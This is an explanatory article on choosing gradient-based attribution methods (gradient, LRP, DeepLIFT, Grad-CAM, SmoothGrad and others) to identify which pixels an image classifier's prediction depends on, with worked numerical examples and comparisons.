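# Choosing a gradient-based explanation method to find the sensitive pixels of an image

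## What counts as a sensitive pixel

Gradient-based explanation methods score each pixel of an image for its part in a neural network's classification. Engineers use them to check, for example, whether a network that labels photographs of dogs relies on the dog or on the grass behind it. Many users also treat the highest-scoring pixels as the "sensitive" ones, meaning the pixels the prediction depends on. The methods often mark different pixels on the same image, partly because "sensitive" has at least three meanings, and each requires a different calculation.

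### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, and computes a class score, or logit, for each class on a fixed list. It picks the class with the highest score. A final step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 67, 24 and 9 per cent. When the list of classes is long, the highest probability can be modest. In Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network with 1,000 classes labels a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound" at 35 per cent.

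Explanation methods usually use the class score before softmax. The probability after softmax also depends on the scores of the other classes. If the score of 1 in the example above falls to 0, the probability of the leading class rises from 67 to 79 per cent, although its own score has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), one of the first papers on pixel attribution, uses the score instead of the probability for this reason when generating images to maximise a class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, also defines the quantity to explain as the score before softmax.

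The gradient is the list of derivatives of the class score with respect to every pixel value, evaluated at the given image. If a pixel's derivative is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near that image its score is approximately a weighted sum, S(x) ≈ w · x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w the gradient and b a constant. Simonyan and colleagues used this approximation to justify the gradient, because in a weighted sum the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters for the class.

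An attribution map gives each pixel one score and arranges the scores in the shape of the image. Many papers call it a saliency map or a sensitivity map. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display, a heatmap with red for pixels that raise the class score and blue for pixels that lower it. The map is a local explanation, which means it covers one prediction on one image, and the model may work quite differently on another.

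### Three meanings of "sensitive"

A two-pixel example shows the difference. The pixels, a and b, have brightness values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the class score is f = 3a + b. In this image a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, so a is nearly black, b is nearly white, and the score is 1.2.

Marginal response is the amount by which the score moves when a pixel changes very slightly. It is measured by the gradient, which here is (3, 1). Brightening a by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, while brightening b by the same amount raises it by 0.01, so a ranks first. This is the right quantity for anyone who plans to alter the image, since it identifies the pixels where the least change has the most effect. It does not explain the score that the image already has. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a photograph that a network correctly labels "rooster", in which yellow flowers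 hide part of the bird. The score is sensitive to the flower pixels, even though yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster, because changing those pixels in the right way would reveal more of the bird and most probably raise the score.

Contribution is the part of the score that a pixel accounts for, relative to a reference image that stands for "no information", often a black one. For a weighted sum, it is the pixel's derivative multiplied by the difference between the pixel and its reference value. Against black, this gives 0.3 for a and 0.9 for b. Pixel b ranks first because a, despite its large weight, is almost black. The two contributions add up to 1.2, exactly the score of the image minus the score of the black image, a property called completeness. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses a car detector to illustrate how contribution differs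 from the gradient. The gradient is used to answer "what makes this image more/less a car?", and contribution to answer the more basic "what makes this image a car?".

A different reference image can reverse the order again. Against white, a contributes −2.7 and b contributes −0.1, so the image scores 2.8 less than a white one would, and nearly all of the difference comes from the dark pixel a. Against a mid-grey of 0.5, a contributes −1.2 and b contributes 0.4. Using black as the reference has a drawback. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if zero encodes black, a map that multiplies by the pixel value can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier correctly recognised the ball. Sarpong and Commey list the average image, a sample from the training data and a blurred image among the alternatives.

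Removal is the most literal of the three meanings. It measures how far the network's score falls without the pixel. A network needs a number in every position, so removing a pixel means overwriting it with a fill value such as zero. Setting a to zero lowers f from 1.2 to 0.9, a drop of 0.3. Setting b to zero lowers f from 1.2 to 0.3, a drop of 0.9. These drops equal the contributions against black, as they must for a linear model. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, single-pixel removal and Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients on the way from the reference image to the real one) all give the same answer when the model is linear and the reference is zero.

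Contribution and removal scores can differ when the model is nonlinear. Suppose the score in the example cannot exceed 0.3, so that f = min(3a + b, 0.3). Removing either pixel alone changes nothing, because the other is more than enough to keep the score at 0.3. Both removal scores are therefore zero, and so is the gradient. But removing both pixels lowers the score from 0.3 to 0, and a contribution method with completeness divides this 0.3 between them. Ancona and colleagues suspected the same effect in a network that classifies handwritten digits, where single pixels in the middle of a zero seemed to matter little alone but a good deal together.

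For the original f = 3a + b, then, the gradient ranks a first while contribution against black and removal rank b first, and neither ranking is an error. The lists differ in their units: 3 is score per unit of brightness, and 0.3 is the score that comes from the 0.1 of brightness that pixel a actually has. Ancona and colleagues make the same point with money. If an investment grows by a factor of 1.05 and another by a factor of 10, new money should go to the second. But if someone put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000. (They call the growth factors a "local" attribution and the dollar amounts a "global" one. Both still explain a single case.)

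Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) generalize the argument in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. They choose a set of changes to the image and use the explanation to predict how much each one will move the score. The explanation's infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual movements, so lower is better. For vanishingly small changes to one pixel at a time, the gradient has the lowest infidelity. For changes that set one pixel to zero, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is the one that gives the removal scores when multiplied by the image. The best explanation therefore depends on which changes one wants to predict.

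This matters in practice because methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). They think the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed until someone states the assumptions behind each.

### From a map to a set of pixels

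A user who wants "the sensitive pixels" has to turn a map, which has a score for every pixel, into a set of pixels. This takes a few decisions that papers often mention only in passing, and each can change which pixels are in the set.

Which pixels count as sensitive can depend on how the sign of the score is treated. *A matter of attitude* (2023) explains that a positive gradient means a higher pixel value would raise the class score, and a negative gradient means a lower value would. Absolute values discard this direction, but a set of the highest signed values leaves out every pixel with a strongly negative score. With the mid-grey reference above, pixel a contributes −1.2 and pixel b contributes 0.4, so a ranks first by absolute value and b ranks first by signed value.

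Whether to keep the sign of a score or take its absolute value depends on the images and on what the scores mean. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digit is always white, so Smilkov and colleagues treat a positive gradient as a signal for the class. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found that absolute values gave clearer pictures. They suggest this may be because a ball has a negative gradient when it is dark on a bright background and a positive one when it is white on a dark background. The case for keeping the sign is stronger when scores measure a pixel's contribution or the effect of removing it, because a negative score then marks evidence against the class, and absolute values would group it with evidence in favour. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*,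 compared maps with and without absolute values on three image collections and found that they highlighted notably different regions, especially in small images.

In a colour image, the gradient has three values per pixel, so we also have to decide how to combine them. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest magnitude. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* describes summing a pixel's three relevance scores, which suits scores that measure contributions because it preserves their total over the image. *There and Back Again* (2020), which covers the wider problem of merging many channels into one score per location, adds the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values. An example with three invented pixels shows how much this choice can matter.

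| Gradient (red, green, blue) | Sum | Largest magnitude | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel P: (3, −3, 0) | 0 | 3 | **4.2** |
| Pixel Q: (2, 2, 2) | **6** | 2 | 3.5 |
| Pixel R: (3.5, 0, 0) | 3.5 | **3.5** | 3.5 |

Each rule ranks a different pixel highest. The sum measures how the score responds when all three colours brighten equally, so it is small at pixel P, where a shift from green to red would raise the score sharply. The norm measures the response to the most effective small colour change of a given size, and the largest magnitude measures the response to the most effective change in a single colour.

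The next step is to choose a cut-off. A fixed threshold keeps every pixel above some value, so the number of pixels kept may vary widely between images. Taking the top k per cent fixes the number in advance. In an image 224 pixels square, the top 5 per cent is about 2,500 pixels, whether the evidence sits in one small patch or spreads over the whole picture, and even if the map is pure noise. Simonyan and colleagues used percentage cut-offs to locate objects. They sampled the object's colours from pixels above the 95 per cent quantile and the background's from pixels below the 30 per cent quantile. They left the rest to a colour segmentation program, because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of the object. *Beyond Explainability* (Kumar, Ben Daya and colleagues, 2019) uses a plain threshold to select susceptible pixels from maps made by SmoothGrad, a method that averages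 gradients over noisy copies of the image.

Even adjustments for display can change which pixels count as sensitive. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels have much higher gradients than the average, so they cap scores at the 99th percentile to keep the map from looking almost black. Suppose the highest score is 10 and the 99th percentile is 2. A threshold at half the maximum admits scores above 5 before capping and scores above 1 afterwards. A set made up of the top 5 per cent of pixels would not change, because capping only creates ties within the top 1 per cent.

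### Faithfulness, stability and visual noise

Faithfulness is how well a map shows what the model uses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Its example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. This may be the worst case, because the judge will believe the explanation. Similarly, a map that neatly covers the dog in an image looks right even if the network relied on the grass. Faithfulness also depends on what "sensitive" means. The scores (3, 1) are exact if it means marginal response, but they wrongly predict the effect of removal.

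Researchers have no ground truth for what a network uses, so they test the faithfulness of explanations with proxy measures such as infidelity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, notes that these measures rest on different assumptions and that conclusions drawn from them can vary across tasks and models.

Stability is how little the map changes when the image changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. Yeh and colleagues measure it by max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map over all images within a small distance of the original. Visual noise is a scatter of high and low scores among neighbouring pixels in a single map, with no pattern that a viewer can recognise. Smilkov and colleagues caution that one cannot tell in advance whether such noise reflects how the network classifies images or has a more superficial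 cause.

A method can easily be stable without being faithful. Consider one that gives both pixels in the example a score of 2 for every image and every classifier. Its max-sensitivity is zero, the best possible value, and its maps have no visual noise, but they carry no information. Using them to predict the effect of setting a pixel to zero gives a drop of 0.2 for a and 1.8 for b, when the true drops are 0.3 and 0.9. The predictions would be the same for the opposite classifier, f = a + 3b. Yeh and colleagues show more generally that if stability is the only goal, the best explanation is a constant one.

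The gradient of f = 3a + b is (3, 1) for every image, so its max-sensitivity is also zero, and a stability test cannot distinguish it from the useless map. Gradient times input gives each pixel's exact contribution, but it does worse on the same test because brightening a by 0.01 changes a's score by 0.03.

A map can look noisy and still be perfectly faithful. The gradient map of a linear classifier with thousands of input pixels and irregular weights looks like static, yet it is exact and identical for every image. Smoothing it would make it easier to look at but less accurate. Smoothing can help with deep networks, which are not linear. Yeh and colleagues found that a moderate amount improved both stability and infidelity in most of their cases.

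## Methods that use one backward pass

Measuring the effect of removing each pixel of a 224-by-224 image takes more than 50,000 runs of the network. Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train networks, gives a number for every pixel after one run forwards and one run backwards. The oldest and fastest attribution methods all rely on it. They differ mainly in how they treat the signal on its way back, and Grad-CAM stops it well before it reaches the pixels.

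### Backpropagation to the pixels

A network computes the class score in layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer below by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. In image networks this function is often a ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the class score back to the pixels. It starts with a signal of 1 at the chosen class score and 0 at the others. At each connection it multiplies the signal by the connection's weight, and it adds signals that reach the same unit. At a ReLU it keeps the signal if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. If the input was negative, it sets the signal to zero, because a small change in the input would leave the output at zero. The number that reaches a pixel is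 the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. Ancona and colleagues write the same derivative as a sum over the paths from the pixel to the score, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its nonlinear functions.

The capped score min(3a + b, 0.3) from the two-pixel example needs only one ReLU unit, h = ReLU(0.3 − 3a − b), and equals 0.3 − h. The signal is 1 at the score and −1 at h, because the score subtracts h. In a dark image with a = 0.02 and b = 0.1, the sum inside the ReLU is 0.14, so the ReLU lets the signal through. Multiplying it by the weights −3 and −1 gives derivatives of 3 at pixel a and 1 at pixel b. In the original image, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the sum is −0.9, so the ReLU blocks the signal and both derivatives are zero.

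### The plain gradient and gradient times input

The plain gradient uses these derivatives as they are. For the pixel in row i and column j, Simonyan and colleagues define the map as M_ij = max_c |∂S/∂x_ijc|, where S is the class score and c runs over the three colours. The map has one value per pixel, which measures how strongly the class score responds to a small change in that pixel. Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image, so a map from a single pass may look rougher than theirs.

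The plain gradient's best-known weakness is saturation. In the capped example, both derivatives are zero once the score reaches its limit. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a network of the same kind to argue that a unit can carry meaningful information even where its gradient is zero. They also point out that gradients can change abruptly. A ReLU with one input x and a bias of −10 outputs 0 until x exceeds 10. Its gradient is 0 at x = 9.9 and 1 at x = 10.1, although the output has risen by only 0.1. Plain gradient maps of deep networks also tend to look noisy.

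Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value: R_i = x_i · ∂S/∂x_i. It keeps the sign and the full resolution, and it is meant to measure each pixel's contribution. According to Ancona and colleagues, it began as a way to make maps sharper, and it remains unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image itself. Multiplying by the image makes the image's edges appear in the map regardless of how the network uses them.

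The product also fixes the reference image at zero, as Shrikumar and colleagues note, so the black ball mentioned earlier scores zero when zero encodes black. Suppose a classifier detects a dark spot by computing S = 5(1 − x) from one pixel. The score is 5 when the pixel is black (x = 0) and 0 when it is white (x = 1), and the derivative is always −5. Gradient times input gives the black pixel −5 × 0 = 0, although its darkness produced the whole score.

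Gradient times input gives a score of zero to any pixel whose input value is zero, and which pixels those are depends on how the software prepares the image. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on zero-centred images, in which zero represents the average colour of the training images. For such a network, black pixels could get large scores, and pixels of average colour would get zero. A user therefore needs to know which colour zero represents before multiplying the gradient by the input.

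Gradient times input does not fix saturation or jumps. For the capped score, it is zero at both pixels. For the ReLU with a bias of −10, it gives x a contribution of 10.1 when the output is only 0.1. The bias contributes the other −10, which the map does not show.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus introduced deconvolution in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to show which input patterns activate a unit inside a network. It keeps one activation in a layer, sets the others to zero, and sends the remaining one back down to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this amounts to computing a gradient except at the ReLUs, where backpropagation blocks the signal if the forward sum was negative, while deconvolution blocks it if the signal coming down is negative. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues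 proposed guided backpropagation, which blocks the signal if either value is negative.

| Sum inside the ReLU (forward) | Signal from above (backward) | Backpropagation passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the forward sum is −2 and the signal is 3, deconvolution passes the signal through a unit that was off for this image and so had no influence on its score. When the sum is 2 and the signal is −3, both modified methods discard the signal at a unit that was on and was lowering the score. Springenberg and colleagues note that neither method computes a true gradient.

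Deconvolution also needs information from max-pooling layers, which many convolutional networks contain. These layers keep only the highest value in each small patch, and deconvolution needs a record of where each of these values came from. Springenberg and colleagues had built a network without max-pooling, and deconvolution produced no sharp, recognisable structure from its higher layers. They then added max-pooling to the trained network to record the positions. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without these positions, while deconvolution failed completely without them. Since adding the pooling after training might have put deconvolution at a disadvantage, they also tried a network trained with max-pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures. They judged the pictures by eye, so they compared visual noise and did not test faithfulness.

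The map looks cleaner because of the blocking rule. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of guided backpropagation, explains that a pixel stands out only if at least one path from it to the output has every ReLU active and every derivative positive. Many pixels have no such path, so the map contains far more zeros than the gradient does. The method therefore finds pixels that support the presence of features which support the class, and this does not exactly match any of the three senses of "sensitive".

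Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, call the inability to show negative influence a clear drawback of both methods. The methods can also miss pixels that raise the score. In the dark image above, the gradient is (3, 1), so brightening either pixel raises the score. It does this by reducing h, a unit that counts against the class. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal at h because it is negative (−1), so both pixels get an attribution of zero. There may be many such pixels when a network recognises a class partly by ruling out other classes.

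Guided backpropagation's maps also depend little on the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog for which the method's "tiger cat" and "boxer" maps are very similar. The method also does badly in tests that replace the network's weights with random ones. Even though its maps can look crisp, it is therefore a poor choice for finding the pixels behind one particular decision.

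### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT both aim to measure each pixel's contribution. Their original descriptions look quite different from a gradient, but Ancona and colleagues proved that one rule covers LRP's common epsilon version, DeepLIFT's Rescale version and gradient times input. Each method runs backpropagation as usual, except that at each nonlinear function φ it multiplies the signal by a number g instead of the slope. At the pixels, it multiplies the result by the pixel value x, or by the difference between x and the reference value x̄. In the formulas, z is the sum that enters φ for the actual image, and z̄ is the same sum for the reference image.

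| Method | Number g at each nonlinear function | Factor at the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | φ′(z), the slope at z | x |
| Epsilon-LRP | φ(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (φ(z) − φ(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | x − x̄ |

In its original form, LRP starts with the class score as the output's "relevance" and divides it among the units below according to what each one supplied. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs supplied 2 and 1 of its sum, they receive 4 and 2. The epsilon rule for unit i is

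R_i = Σ_j [w_ji x_i / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j))] R_j

where j runs over the units that i feeds, w_ji is the weight between them, and z_j is the whole sum at j, including its bias. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from the shares of the biases and whatever the small number ε takes away. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, explains that ε absorbs relevance when the contributions to a unit are weak or contradictory. If two inputs supply 1 and −0.9, the sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 10 and −9. With ε = 0.1 it splits into 5 and −4.5, and half of the total disappears.

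Epsilon-LRP gives the same map as gradient times input when every nonlinear function in the network is a ReLU and ε is small enough to ignore. This is because a ReLU's output divided by its input equals its slope, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative inputs. Epsilon-LRP on such a network therefore also assigns zero to black pixels.

With other functions, the two methods give different scores, and the difference is sometimes large. A sigmoid, which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1, outputs about 0.5 for a sum of 0.01. Its slope there is about 0.25, but φ(z)/z is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP failed to give meaningful maps for sigmoid networks, with the scores concentrated on a few pixels, and they suspect that these large ratios are the cause. Their result covers only the epsilon rule, not other LRP rules. A related method, deep Taylor decomposition,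 gives only positive scores because it assumes that the image contains no evidence against the class.

DeepLIFT compares the image with a reference image that the user chooses. It runs the reference through the network, records the activation of every unit, and explains the difference in the score by the differences in the pixels. Shrikumar and colleagues designed it to satisfy completeness, which they call "summation-to-delta". For the capped score with a black reference, the sum inside the ReLU is 0.3 for the reference and −0.9 for the image, so the ReLU's output falls from 0.3 to 0. The ratio g is −0.3 / −1.2 = 0.25. The signal of −1 becomes −0.25, and multiplying by the weights gives 0.75 at a and 0.25 at b. Multiplied by the brightness differences of 0.1 and 0.9, these become 0.075 and 0.225, which add up to the full 0.3 change in the score. Gradient times input and epsilon-LRP both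 give zero to each pixel here, leaving the whole score to the bias.

The example also shows that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule is not always equivalent to gradient times input, although *Robust Explainability* calls them equivalent. Ancona and colleagues proved that the two agree in a ReLU network if the reference is zero and there are no biases, but most real networks have biases. DeepLIFT also removes the jump at the ReLU with a bias of −10. With a reference of zero, it gives x a contribution of 0.1 when the output is 0.1.

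DeepLIFT users have to choose a reference image. Shrikumar and colleagues used black for handwritten digits because it is the background colour, and they suggest computing scores against several references in some cases. The Rescale rule can also be misleading when a score requires two pixels at once. For example, the score S = min(a, b) can be computed as a − ReLU(a − b). With a = 0.9, b = 0.4 and a black reference, setting either pixel to zero removes the whole score of 0.4, but Rescale assigns all of it to b and none to a. To deal with such cases, Shrikumar and colleagues added the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately.

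Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually gives results very close to those of Integrated Gradients with less computation. The results differ in networks that multiply activations by each other, such as some recurrent networks for text, where DeepLIFT also loses completeness. Both epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT require more access to the network than a plain gradient does, because the software must replace the backward rule at every nonlinear function. This takes a few lines of code in the TensorFlow library.

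### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores regions of the image. The later layers of a convolutional network hold a stack of feature maps, small grids that each record where in the image a learned pattern appears. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between having patterns complex enough to matter for a class and keeping information about where they are. The calculation has four steps.

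1. Run the image forward and keep the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer.
2. Backpropagate the class score to these maps and average the gradient over the Z positions of each map. This gives one weight per map: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, and set negative values to zero: L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).
4. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between cell centres by weighted averages.

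Suppose the class is "dog" and there are two 2×2 feature maps. One responds to dog faces, with an activation of 2 in the top left cell and a weight of 0.5. The other responds to cat faces, with an activation of 3 in the bottom right cell and a weight of −0.4. The weighted sum is 1 at the top left and −1.2 at the bottom right. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so only the top left cell remains. Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU because negative cells are likely to belong to other classes. They found that without it, the explanation map sometimes covered more than the chosen class and located objects less well. A user looking for evidence against the class has to leave out the ReLU.

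Grad-CAM roughly measures contribution, since it multiplies a gradient by an activation. The match is exact if the network averages each final feature map and feeds the averages into a single linear layer. The cell values before the ReLU then add up to the class score, apart from the bias. In other networks, the average gradient is an approximation that can miss large contributions. For example, a map whose gradient is 1 in one half and −1 in the other gets a weight of zero and is left out of the result, even if its activation lies entirely in the half where the gradient is positive.

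Programs with the same name may also compute different things. In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) found some implementations that start from the probability after softmax and others that set negative gradients to zero before averaging. It helps to check the code before comparing maps from two libraries.

### From grid cells to single pixels

Grad-CAM computes its scores on a grid far coarser than the image. Selvaraju and colleagues report a grid of 14 by 14 cells for VGG and AlexNet, two early convolutional networks. If the last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 cells and the image is 224 by 224 pixels, Grad-CAM computes one score for each block of 32 by 32 pixels.

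Enlarging the grid produces a smooth map with a separate value at almost every pixel, but it adds no information about the network. If two neighbouring cells score 1 and 0, the enlarged map falls by about 0.03 per pixel between their centres. A pixel on the edge of a dog's ear may score higher than the grass pixel next to it only because it is one pixel closer to the centre of the higher-scoring cell. The top 5 per cent of the map covers about two and a half cells, usually as one or two rounded patches whose boundaries come from the interpolation.

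A cell locates the evidence for a high score only roughly, because a unit in a late layer usually draws on an area of the image much larger than its own square, and the evidence may lie partly outside that square. Grad-CAM can therefore support a statement such as "the evidence is around the dog's head", but it cannot identify which pixels of the head matter most. An earlier layer has a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps distinguish classes much less well. Grad-CAM has the same limit on vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and process each as a "token". *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) applies Grad-CAM to them by arranging the tokens of the last block in a grid. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each cell covers 256 pixels.

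Selvaraju and colleagues tried to recover the detail with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog. But Grad-CAM's values hardly vary between neighbouring pixels, so the ranking of those pixels in the product comes almost entirely from guided backpropagation. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that, like guided backpropagation, the product misses negative signals.

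### What Grad-CAM++ changes

Grad-CAM++ changes the weights of the feature maps but keeps the same coarse grid as Grad-CAM. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017, *Grad-CAM++*) designed it because they found that Grad-CAM often missed some objects when an image contained several of one class, and often covered only part of a single object. They trace both faults to Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients. In their example, three feature maps with 80 positions each detect a pattern at 15, 4 and 2 positions. If the gradient is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere, the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller patterns fade from the final map.

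To fix this, Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients and gives each position its own coefficient: w_k = Σ_ij α^k_ij · ReLU(∂Y/∂A^k_ij), where Y is the exponential of the class score. In the example, coefficients of 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 would give all three maps a weight of 1. For real networks, the paper derives a formula for the coefficients from higher derivatives, which still needs only one backward pass.

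Lerma and Lucas dispute that the formula does this. They ran 10,000 photographs through VGG16 and found that most non-zero coefficients were close to 1/2. If every coefficient were 1/2, the weights in the example would be 7.5, 2 and 1, in the same proportions as in Grad-CAM. They also found occasional coefficients larger than a million in magnitude, because the formula divides by a number that can be close to zero. They conclude that Grad-CAM++ is practically Grad-CAM with only positive gradients, and that dropping the negative ones explains most of its advantage. This fits Chattopadhyay and colleagues' own results, in which performance fell significantly when they included negative gradients. The evidence on the coefficients comes from a single network. Nishankar and colleagues report that Grad-CAM++ collapses on transformers with global self-attention.

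The table sets out what each method offers someone choosing pixels.

| Method | Sense of "sensitive" served | Resolution | Sign | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Marginal response | Single pixels | Both, unless the user takes absolute values | Gradients at the pixels |
| Gradient times input | Contribution against a zero image, exact for linear models | Single pixels | Both | Gradients at the pixels |
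| Deconvolution | None exactly; patterns that excite a unit | Single pixels | Negative signals blocked at each ReLU | Changed ReLU rule and max-pooling positions |
| Guided backpropagation | None exactly; support through positive paths | Single pixels | Negative signals blocked at each ReLU | Changed ReLU rule |
| Epsilon-LRP | Contribution; same as gradient times input in ReLU networks | Single pixels | Both | Changed rule at every nonlinear function |
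| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | Contribution against a chosen reference | Single pixels | Both | Changed rule at every nonlinear function, and a run on the reference |
| Grad-CAM | Approximate contribution of a region | Grid cells, such as 32 by 32 pixels | Positive only | Activations and gradients at a late layer |
| Grad-CAM++ | Approximate contribution of a region | Grid cells, such as 32 by 32 pixels | Positive only | Activations and gradients at a late layer |

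## Methods that average many gradients or test many altered images

A single backward pass describes how the network behaves at one image. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients averages them along a line from a reference image to the real one. Occlusion, RISE and LIME use no gradients and instead measure how the score changes when parts of the image are hidden. These methods typically need tens to thousands of runs of the network. The capped score min(3a + b, 0.3) is a useful test case for them because its gradient is zero for both pixels when a = 0.1 and b = 0.9.

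### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues found that a derivative can fluctuate sharply between images that look the same to a person. They concluded that its average over nearby images would be more meaningful than its value at a single image. SmoothGrad estimates this average in three steps.

1. Make n copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
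2. Compute the gradient map M of each noisy copy.
3. Average the n maps pixel by pixel: M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ_k M(x + ε_k), where ε_k is the noise in copy k.

In the capped example with σ = 0.2, about 92 per cent of noisy copies are still at the cap, where the gradient is (0, 0). In the other 8 per cent, the noise pulls 3a + b below 0.3 and the gradient is (3, 1), so the average is about (0.23, 0.08). SmoothGrad therefore measures marginal response in a neighbourhood of the image, and it helps with saturation only if the noise moves some copies off the flat part of the score. With σ = 0.1, only about 0.2 per cent of copies fall below the cap, so a map made from 50 copies would usually be zero at both pixels.

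Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a percentage of the difference between the highest and lowest pixel values. They recommend 10 to 20 per cent, which seemed to balance a sharp map against the structure of the original image, although the best level varied between images. They saw little change in the maps when n rose above 50 copies. They chose both values by looking at maps, mainly from a single network, Inception v3. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) also describes the experiments behind the recommendation as qualitative.

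They also compared SmoothGrad with other methods by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found its maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, with the highlights more often on the object. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but tended to fail on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. For images containing two classes, such as a cat and a dog, they subtracted one class's map from the other's and judged that SmoothGrad separated the classes best. These results concern how noisy and plausible the maps look, and do not show that the highlighted pixels matter more to the network.

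A fixed noise level also pushes some pixels outside the valid range of values. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, applied SmoothGrad with 20 per cent noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that 12.62 per cent of the noisy pixel values lay outside this range. They argue that these values leave noise in the map that averaging more copies does not remove. Their variant, AdaptGrad, sets σ for each pixel according to its distance from the nearest limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.1 gets a σ of about 0.045 under their recommended setting, instead of 0.2, and a fully black pixel gets no noise. AdaptGrad therefore tests smaller changes to very dark and very bright pixels.

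SmoothGrad can also average the maps of other explanation methods, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines it in this general form. Smilkov and colleagues applied it to Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation and found that the maps from both became more coherent. However, averaging doesn't correct the underlying method's flaws, so smoothed guided backpropagation still discards negative signals.

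Versions of SmoothGrad differ in when they take absolute values. If a pixel's derivatives in two noisy copies of the image are 2 and −2, averaging first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 2. The original formula averages signed derivatives. Sarpong and Commey average absolute values instead, but point out that only the signed version is the exact gradient of a smoothed class score.

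### SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad

SmoothGrad-squared squares the derivatives of each noisy copy before averaging them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call it an unpublished variant but note that it is the default in SmoothGrad's open-source code. Someone who runs that code may therefore get SmoothGrad-squared without realising it. VarGrad computes the variance of the derivatives across the copies instead of their mean.

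Both variants use the same two settings as SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues averaged 15 copies and credited that number to the SmoothGrad paper, although that paper's experiments support using about 50.

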